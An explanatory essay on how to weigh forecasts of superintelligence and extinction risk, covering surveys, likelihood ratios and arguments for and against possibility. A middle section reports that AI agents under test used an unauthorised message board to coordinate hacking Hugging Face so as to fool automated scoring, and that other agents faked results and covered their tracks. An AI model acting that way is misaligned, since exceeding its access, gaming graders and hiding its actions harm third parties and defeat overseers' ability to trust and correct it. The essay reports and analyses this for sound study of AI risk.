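# Judging forecasts of superintelligence and weighing unlikely catastrophes

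## What is being claimed, and what has to be decided

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of cognitive work, from proving theorems to running a company. A chess program that beats every grandmaster comes nowhere near this, because it does only one thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding term for an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the usual reason for linking the two. If people can build a machine of roughly human ability, that machine might help to build a better one, which might build a better one still, until ability is far above the human level.

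People were already worried about where AI might lead by the early 1970s. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered thought the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial. By 2023 the subject had reached heads of government. O'Shaughnessy (2023) observed this with some alarm in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He considers the talk overblown, but grants that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will one day exist. Anyone who has to set a research budget or vote on a law must therefore judge without proof.

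### Catastrophe, probability and expected cost

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be one, even if it left billions alive.

News reports often use "catastrophe" for something much smaller than human extinction. In the study behind IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The threshold was a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or US$100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Those percentages are therefore not estimates of the chance of human extinction.

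Probability here means degree of belief. When someone says that a parcel has a 70% chance of arriving on Friday, the number expresses how confident they are, given what the shop promised and what the post is usually like. They haven't counted how often identical parcels arrived on time. The number should change when the tracking page does, and it has to obey the ordinary rules of probability, so the same person must give a 30% chance to the parcel not arriving on Friday. People disagree about whether such numbers deserve any weight when the event has no precedent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by two critics of such forecasts, describes them as feelings dressed up as numbers. Even on that view the numbers are useful, because "I am 5% confident" is easier to compare and challenge than "it might happen".

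The expected cost of a choice is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a cyclist who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a shop might have a 2% chance of losing the bicycle, worth £500, and a 10% chance of losing only the £20 lamp (the numbers are illustrative). The expected cost is then 0.02 × £500 + 0.10 × £20 = £12. The cyclist will most likely lose nothing, but it would still be sensible to take ten seconds to lock the bicycle.

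### Believing, studying, acting

People arguing about superintelligence often treat three decisions as one: whether to believe a claim, whether to study it, and whether to act on it. The answers can differ, as when a cyclist locks a bicycle without believing that a thief is coming.

Doctors routinely separate what to believe from what to do. Suppose a patient has a kind of lump that is harmless in 95 cases out of 100 (an illustrative figure). The doctor should not conclude that the patient has cancer, but she should order a biopsy before deciding whether to operate, because the test is minor compared with what it might reveal.

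Belief in a claim should depend only on the evidence, not on how dreadful the outcome would be or whether it sounds like science fiction. But a claim that is probably false can still be worth studying if the study takes few resources and the result could change what somebody does. Even a small study uses some resources, though, and O'Shaughnessy points out that governments have limited attention, money and political capital, so time spent on hypothetical systems can leave less time for privacy or disinformation.

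Whether to act depends on how burdensome a measure is, who bears the burden, and whether anyone can reverse it. "Acting on superintelligence" covers measures as different as asking a company to report its test results and forbidding it to train a model without a licence. O'Shaughnessy's examples are among the more burdensome. He argues that licences would make it hard for small firms and open-source developers to compete, and that a belief in imminent superintelligence could push the United States towards more extreme controls on China's access to chips, with a greater risk of conflict. These are good reasons to want strong evidence before taking those steps, but much weaker reasons to oppose a modest research programme.

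AI as Normal Technology objects to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction risk. It argues that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a reason, and that a probability alone isn't one. It has no objection to such forecasting as an academic activity, and it allows that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. It also accepts that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority. Its disagreement with people who worry about extinction is therefore mainly about whether anyone has grounds for putting the risk at 10%.

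Both camps make the mistake of going straight from a claim about the evidence to a decision. A sceptic who says nobody should spend money looking into the risk, because nobody has shown it is real, hasn't considered how much the research would cost. People who are worried make the same mistake if they conclude that we must stop now just because we cannot rule out a catastrophe. They still have to consider what we would lose by stopping, among other things.

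### Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

"Superintelligence will destroy us" is hardly a claim at all as it stands, since nobody could say what observation next year would count against it. A usable version names the capability, the date, the conditions and the consequence. For instance:

> By the end of 2040, unless war or law halts AI research, some company or government will run an AI system that outperforms the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Within ten years of that, humanity will have died out or permanently lost the power to decide its own future.

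Whether it seems absurd or likely, the claim is now specific enough to be wrong. If AI systems still fail in 2038 at work that a competent junior employee can do, it will have become less probable. The forecast's conditions should be few and easy to check, because a forecaster who attaches enough of them can never be shown to be wrong. If war halts research, for example, the forecast no longer applies and can't be counted as wrong.

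Müller and Bostrom tried to define their terms carefully when they surveyed four groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013, receiving 170 responses. They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" and coined "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, then asked for the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Even with this definition, one expert replied that he or she could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most professions" was also imprecise, because it could mean most of the job titles on a list or the jobs that most people do.

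The claim also hides several smaller claims, each of which could be false by itself:

1. **Possible in principle.** No law of nature or logic rules superintelligence out.
2. **Reachable by the date.** The knowledge, computing power and money could be in place by then.
3. **Actually built.** People who could build it go ahead.
4. **Dangerous.** Left to run, it would bring about an existential catastrophe.
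5. **Not averted.** Nobody prevents the catastrophe in time.

The probability that all five steps come true is the product of their probabilities, each estimated as if the earlier steps had come true. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the product is about 6.8%. Disproving any step reduces the total to zero, but a reader who only doubts the date, and halves its probability, still gets about 3.4%.

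The assumption about earlier steps is easy to forget, and forgetting it distorts the answer. If somebody has built superintelligence, then no government stopped the project, which is some evidence about how well governments will manage the danger afterwards. Someone who estimates the fifth step by thinking about governments today will miss this evidence. The third and fifth steps also depend on human choices, so people who heed a warning can make the disaster less likely, and that wouldn't mean the warning was mistaken.

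Breaking the claim into parts shows where people disagree. O'Shaughnessy mostly addresses the date, arguing that progress that comes from more data and computing power may stall or become too expensive to continue. He leaves open that superintelligence might come some day. Müller and Bostrom's survey produced two results that are hard to reconcile on whether high-level machine intelligence is possible. Only two respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which it would have a 10% chance of existing, which suggests that nearly all of them thought it possible. On the same form, nearly 18% had ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to building it.

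The same questionnaire asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, then estimate how soon machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Respondents then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, giving an average of 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom report these figures under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but the question told respondents to assume only high-level machine intelligence. The 18% is therefore an estimate of the chance of catastrophe given high-level machine intelligence, and it already includes doubt about whether superintelligence would follow. Multiplying it by the 75% would count that doubt twice.

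### How wording moves the date

Much of the public argument is about dates, and a forecast date depends heavily on what exactly is being forecast. Three organisations supply many of the figures in circulation. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from thousands of people. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. Its latest dates are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts, a research project, surveys researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its newest round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the dates. AI Impacts collected those answers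 in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

| Who answered, and when | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | The first "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | The first "general" AI system | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
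| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |

On Metaculus the change from "weakly general" to "general" is worth more than three years. Both labels stand for bundles of tests, and the harder bundle includes a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. News about AI has moved the answers less than that. In February 2025 Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave October 2027 for the weaker system and July 2032 for the stronger. By June 2026 the median for the weaker system on Metaculus had slipped to June 2028, before it came back to September 2027. (How far capability trends justify any of these dates is a question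 for "Weighing the evidence for an arrival date".)

Another Metaculus question has a title that suggests far more than its test requires. Forecasters had to estimate the probability of human–machine intelligence "parity" before 2040. The machine only had to outscore people in an exam, although "parity" sounds like AGI.

The gap between the two AI Impacts dates is much stranger. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116, 69 years later. In the next survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Yet the AI Impacts wiki defines the two milestones similarly. High-level machine intelligence means AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could be built to do the same for any occupation.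 Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the second milestone to arrive with the first, or soon after. Portfolio reports that the researchers say the reason for the gap is unclear. Perhaps people picture nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation" but not when asked about "every task". Whatever the cause, the forecast depends so heavily on the question that a writer who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 has in effect chosen the conclusion.

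The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI depends on a condition that summaries tend to omit. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and the 2050 date assumes that they will. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or roughly 40%, since medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. The 80% is also a forecast of what panellists will say. The institute had to correct an earlier result that overlooked this kind of distinction after a reader objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts had guessed, on average, that 23% of the panel would, by 2030, choose the "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI, but the institute's report had presented that share of the panel as the scenario's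 probability.

Under a looser definition, AGI may be here already. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). For them AGI meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The poll is small, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think. But it does show that two people could agree about every machine now running and still disagree about whether AGI is here or decades off, because they define AGI differently.

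Specialists mix up the definitions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the whole field, cites the 69-year gap from the AI Impacts survey but pairs it with Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a "typical human". AI Impacts uses the same term for a machine that beats human workers at every task, which is a far higher bar.

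Some answers depend less on wording. AI Impacts has asked researchers about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, in four different wordings. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. This consistency is a reason not to dismiss every survey figure as an accident of phrasing, though it doesn't show that 5% is correct. The section "Deciding how far to trust the forecasters" discusses how well such forecasters do.

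## Telling an unproven claim from a disproven one

People who call superintelligence unproven often go on to treat it as disproven. The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström took up this mistake in 2017, after two colleagues in Gothenburg gave a seminar against the idea that superintelligence might arrive within a century or so. All three agreed that it was possible in principle. Human intelligence comes from physical processes, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. They disagreed about whether human engineers could get there in time, and Häggström stated the disagreement as two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true:

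- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard. Except perhaps by extreme luck, human technology will not reach it by 2100.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy. It is within reach of human technology by 2100, if nothing hampers progress.

### Two people who each demand proof

The philosopher of science Karl Popper pointed out that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. By Häggström's account, his colleagues treated H1 the same way. They held that H1 stands until somebody builds a superintelligence, and they said any other evidence for H2 shows only a "mere logical possibility". They dismissed the whole idea of scanning a human brain and copying its workings onto faster hardware as soon as somebody mentioned a possible complication.

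Häggström then imagined an opponent with the reverse prejudice. This person argues that if H2 is false, there must be some insurmountable obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Nobody has produced such an obstacle, so the opponent concludes that we must accept H2 and that anything the sceptics offer is a mere logical possibility. Häggström argued that this view is just as arbitrary as his colleagues' view, because H1 and H2 are both claims about how hard an engineering problem is, and neither should be accepted by default.

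O'Shaughnessy comes close to the same mistake when he ends by describing superintelligence as science fiction until evidence emerges. He may only mean that governments should wait for evidence before acting, which is a separate question (see "What standard of evidence a public decision needs").

One of the colleagues later compared H2 to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had examined that fear and found strong reasons to think the danger was tiny. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had pointed out, among other things, that very dense stars have survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays at energies the collider can't match. Nobody had made a comparable argument against H2, so it was merely unproven, not disproven like the collider disaster.

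Häggström's argument doesn't show that H2 is 50% likely, and it doesn't address the question of danger. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a sceptic complains that the other side appeals only to uncertainty, although its doomsday scenario needs several further assumptions. The complaint is fair, and Häggström's two hypotheses don't resolve it.

### Whether new claims start from a low probability

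A sceptic can accept all this and still say that H2 was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence. One reader made this objection to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose argument included the claim that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of appearing within five years. The reader said that superintelligence might appear in any of many decades, each with a chance far below 1%, so anyone who expects it soon needs evidence to overcome that low starting probability.

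This is a better reply than "there is no proof", because it commits the sceptic to a number that other people can question. If the chance is, say, 0.5% per decade, then H2 had a probability of only about 4% in 2017, with eight decades to go. Over a thousand years, the same rate gives about 39%. So a low starting probability for each decade is a reason to doubt early dates, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence will ever come.

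The reader picks a decade at random, but we know which decade we are in. No earlier decade had come close to a Moon landing, but that was a poor guide to the 1960s, because by 1961 the American government had committed itself to one. Money and effort don't guarantee success. Governments have paid for research into fusion power since the 1950s, and no power station runs on it yet. A sensible starting probability would come from comparable efforts, which "Weighing the evidence for an arrival date" considers. Anyone who proposes a probability, high or low, should give a reason for it, just as the believer should.

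### When finding nothing counts against a claim

Suppose a ranger thinks it 50% likely that a lynx lives in a certain valley. She walks through one evening, with a 95% chance of missing any lynx that lives there, and doesn't see one. Her probability should barely move, from 50% to about 49%. Suppose instead that she leaves thirty cameras in the valley all winter, and that a resident lynx would have only a 5% chance of avoiding them all. If the cameras catch nothing, her probability should fall from 50% to about 5%. She could truthfully report "no evidence of lynx" in both cases.

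We can tell an unproven claim from a disproven one using the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a woman looking for a lynx in a wood where one lives has a 95% chance of seeing none on a walk, but only a 5% chance of seeing none with cameras. If there is no lynx, she is certain to see none, so the ratio is 0.95 for the walk and 0.05 for the cameras. A ratio near 1 means that the observation is almost no evidence either way. People forget this when nobody has looked properly. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

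We can do the same calculation for superintelligence. Suppose that in 2000 someone gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, spread evenly over the hundred years, so each year had half a percentage point. After 26 years without superintelligence, 13 of the 50 points for arrival are gone, leaving 37 points for arrival and 50 for no arrival. The probability of arrival by 2100 is now 37/87, or about 43%.

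Someone else gives a 50% chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, again spread evenly, so each year gets five percentage points. If it hasn't arrived after six years, 20 points remain for the last four years, and the other 50 are for it not arriving within the ten years. The probability that it arrives in those last four years is now 20/70, or about 29%. The table adds two more cases, and all the figures are illustrative.

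| Period over which the 50% is spread | Empty years so far | Likelihood ratio | Probability of arrival now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 100 years | 6 | 0.94 | 48% |
| 100 years | 26 | 0.74 | 43% |
| 1,000 years | 26 | 0.97 | 49% |

Six years without superintelligence greatly weaken a ten-year forecast but have almost no effect on a hundred-year one. After ten such years, the ten-year forecast is false. Someone with the hundred-year forecast should now think arrival in the next ten years slightly more likely than any ten-year stretch seemed in 2000. The chance has risen from 5% to 5.7% because the years without superintelligence have ruled out earlier arrival dates. These figures assume that the chance is spread evenly over the hundred years, which is a simplification. A forecast that put most of the chance after 2050 would have been weakened less by now.

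### "Unfalsifiable, so not science"

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) says the fear that AI will kill everyone is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know if we were entering a danger zone. He says the main answer he gets is that he can't prove it won't happen. He is right to reject that answer, which Häggström's imaginary believer also gives.

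A claim that nobody can test may still be true. No amount of waiting can disprove "Superintelligence will exist some day", because the claim has no deadline, while "Superintelligence will never exist" could be disproved tomorrow. The sceptic's apparent advantage in making a refutable claim disappears once both sides name a date, such as the end of 2040.

A forecast of extinction is harder to test, because nobody would be left to record that it was right. People who have to decide beforehand need something they can observe earlier, and Andreessen's view provides it. He says that AI is code that people own, use and control, and that it has no more goals than a toaster. The claim that people control AI has consequences we can check, even if philosophers never agree on whether software has goals. If the claim is true, AI systems shouldn't carry out long, coordinated operations that their operators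 neither ordered nor wanted.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan made famous the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," and its arithmetic is sound. To raise a claim's probability from 1% to 50%, we need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. If the claim starts at 20%, a ratio of 4 is enough. But the slogan gives us no way to decide which claims are extraordinary.

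*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, another LessWrong post, argues that AI ruin is not an extraordinary claim. It derives ruin from five premises that its author finds hard to deny: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and nobody could stop a more intelligent AI. A commenter replies that everyone thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody's claims would ever count as extraordinary. The commenter also doubts the premises. For instance, AI could keep improving without soon surpassing humans.

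The commenter suggests that the public already thinks AI is risky, so the optimist is making the extraordinary claim. That isn't much better, because popularity doesn't make a claim probable. The claim that someone has built a perpetual-motion machine is extraordinary because it contradicts physical laws that have survived an enormous number of tests, and H2 contradicts no such laws. "A superintelligence will kill everyone" is much more specific than H2 and should start with a lower probability, but "every superintelligence will be safe" is also a sweeping claim about machines that nobody has seen.

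### "We cannot know, so it will be fine"

Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, whose position is more careful than that. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels when they were introduced. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario, including extinction, fairly unlikely. He still supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment, and has funded some of it.

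Cowen supports going ahead with AI largely because he thinks holding back would be worse. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so a country can't choose to keep things as they are. A country that holds back would still face upheaval, with fewer benefits, and might leave China to build the technology. The podcast description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) adds that he thinks people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk.

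Alexander considers three ways to argue from uncertainty to safety and finds fault with each. The first is that things that kill humanity are so rare that we should assume AI won't. This depends on which past cases one counts. None of the major inventions since farming wiped us out, but each more intelligent species that succeeded our ancestors, as he tells it, wiped out its predecessor. He also asks us to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, for which there are no past cases to count. The second argument gives extinction a 1% chance because it is just one of a hundred possible futures, but anyone can shrink that figure by inventing more harmless futures, such as one in which the aliens want to buy uranium. The third treats the chance of an unproven danger as zero, which was the mistake people made about Covid.

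These replies work, but the rule Alexander offers instead fails, and Cowen is right that ignorance alone doesn't produce a probability. Alexander says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. Suppose we are totally uncertain whether superintelligence will arrive by 2050, and also whether it will arrive by 2100. Giving 50% to each leaves no chance that it arrives between 2050 and 2100, which is absurd.

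Cowen breaks his own rule when he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. A radical agnostic can't justify that forecast any better than a forecast of doom. Someone can also have a view about the outcome without knowing the details. A bank can't predict which of its borrowers will default, or why, but it can estimate how many will. Cowen could answer that the bank has records of thousands of old loans and nobody has records of old superintelligences. That is a good reason to be unsure how large the risk is, but not to think it is small. These objections don't refute his point that standing still is impossible, but that point is about what we should do, and deciding that requires an estimate of how badly things might go with AI and without it.

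### The warning signs that had not appeared by 2025

So far the only thing missing has been superintelligence itself. If its arrival would be preceded by years of visible warning signs, then the absence of those signs also counts against a near date. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues along these lines. He names three phenomena that the catastrophic scenarios require and says that nobody had observed any of them:

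1. **Sustained recursive self-improvement**, in which a system keeps making itself better, round after round.
2. **Autonomous strategic awareness.**
3. **Intractable lethal misalignment**, where a system has deadly aims that its developers didn't intend and can't correct.

El Louadi notes that sixty years have passed since the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", and he calls for a "Bayesian update" towards scepticism about catastrophe in the near term. But he doesn't work out the likelihood ratio. For most of those sixty years no computer could do useful AI research, so there would have been no self-improvement whichever side was right, and only the last few years provide much evidence. He also accepts that data up to 2025 don't rule out a later acceleration.

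On self-improvement, he reports that people devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. He adds that yearly gains on a test called MMLU shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. The test results are weak evidence, because the maximum score is 100 and the best systems were already around 90. The best-known AI incident of 2026, described below, doesn't supply an example of sustained self-improvement either. The people who investigated it relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) they found AI agents unreliable at that kind of work. An AI system that helps with research under human direction is still some way from one that improves itself without it. ("Weighing the evidence for an arrival date" looks at how much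 of AI development the systems themselves now do.)

El Louadi doesn't define autonomous strategic awareness. If it means something like conscious understanding, nobody knows how to test for it. If it means forming and carrying out coordinated plans that nobody asked for, there is now a clear case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's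 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing a test to help the group.

The agents don't seem to have been trying to do harm. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the answers to a test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By August, METR's investigators had concluded that the attack was part of an effort to learn how to fool the automated scoring.

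The Hugging Face incident was plainly misalignment, though nobody died. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or covering their tracks. That count can't refute El Louadi's claim that rates of catastrophic failure have been falling, because it doesn't include the number of tasks the agents attempted. Nobody yet knows whether the problem is intractable. People might well not see *lethal* misalignment in a superintelligence until it was too late to act, so its absence today is about as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, which means a likelihood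 ratio close to 1.

### How far the 2026 incidents should move anyone

The July incident disproves the idea that AI systems only ever do what their operators want. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Someone who fears catastrophe would expect incidents like this, but so would someone who merely thinks that a system trained to score well will cheat when it can. The agents were also taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that such an incident was 60% likely by now if the fear is justified and 30% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who had put the risk at 5% should raise that estimate to about 9.5%. The incident is even weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because hacking is only one kind of cognitive work.

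Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was much more alarmed. She wrote on her own website that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her opinion deserves attention because she studied the records closely, but nobody can measure how close we are to a takeover. Also, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis, was one of the models that took part in the hacks, and Mother Jones quotes the investigators as saying they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

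The incident also shows that "nobody has observed it" can be weak evidence that something isn't happening. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. A sceptic might have been right to say in June that nobody had reported such behaviour, but OpenAI was monitoring only a small part of where it could have occurred.

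More incidents may not bring optimists and pessimists closer together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen next and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, but the result fits the reaction to the July break-in. People can agree on every detail of it and still disagree about what a more capable system would do.

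### Five kinds of verdict

"Proven" and "disproven" leave out most of the claims that people argue about. Five labels do better:

| Verdict | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | The observations would be very unlikely if the claim were false, and separate checks agree | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Supported | The observations are more likely if the claim is true, but another explanation still fits | More capable agents will also break rules to score well |
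| Open | The observations are about equally likely either way, or nobody has been able to look | Today's training methods could keep a superintelligence under control |
| Undermined | The observations are less likely if the claim is true, but it could still be true | The illustrative ten-year forecast, after six empty years |
| Disproven | A sound argument, or an observation that would be very unlikely if the claim were true, makes it very improbable | The CERN collider will destroy the world; AI agents never act against their operators' wishes |

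An unproven claim may be supported, open or undermined, so we learn very little from the word "unproven" alone. It is also easy to confuse a bad argument for a claim with evidence against it. Someone who finds a flaw in the five premises on LessWrong has removed one reason to expect ruin but hasn't found a reason to expect safety, so they should go back to whatever probability they had before reading the post.

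H2 is unproven. The evidence about AI trends mostly determines which of the three middle labels it deserves. H2 could be disproven long before 2100, but only if somebody showed that there is an obstacle to superintelligence, with an argument as convincing as the physicists' argument about the collider.

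## Checking arguments that superintelligence cannot arrive, or must

Several researchers believe they have found an obstacle that makes superintelligence impossible. Others believe that once machines can design machines, superintelligence must follow. If either group had a sound proof, we would not need to compare forecasts.

A proof that superintelligence cannot arrive has to pass three tests. Its premises must be true of the AI systems people build or could build. Its conclusion must follow from those premises. And the conclusion must rule out superintelligence itself, rather than something a superintelligence wouldn't need.

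The last test is easy to fail. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved strict limits on the simplest kind of neural network, which has a single layer of adjustable connections. Such a network cannot tell, for example, whether exactly one of two switches is on. The mathematics is correct, but a network with one more layer can do this task easily, and today's AI systems have many layers. Anyone who concluded in 1969 that neural networks were a dead end was applying a theorem about single-layer networks to all neural networks.

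### A proof that nobody can learn to imitate people

The best-known recent attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that building AI with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size, whatever method one uses. Suppose a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, on a computer that does a billion steps a second. Size 30 takes about a second, but size 100 takes about 40 trillion years. In those 40 trillion years, a computer a thousand times faster would only reach size 110.

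They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect any number of examples of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any machine-learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person in new situations. The pass mark is very low:

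Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in s. Random guessing succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|, and the program only has to beat that by a margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as the situations get longer to describe, though not too fast, and Dr Ingenia need not succeed every time.

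They call this problem AI-by-Learning and compare it with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program that short does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is intractable. The proof then goes like this:

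1. Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its samples to the method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. That would solve the puzzle quickly, but the puzzle has no quick solution. So nobody can have a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

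Step 5 relies on a conjecture that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. Nearly all computer scientists believe this conjecture, so the argument's flaw is elsewhere.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", however impressive the systems seem.

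### Whether the proof is about people at all

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step where the puzzle's samples replace human data. The method was only supposed to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples may have nothing to do with people and could be the output of a cipher. If a translator said she could learn any human language in a year, we couldn't refute her by showing that she can't read encrypted messages.

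One could instead define the method as something that learns from any samples, and Guerzhoy reports that the paper's appendix does so. The theorem then holds, but it means only that no fast method can learn everything from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary; a person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess.

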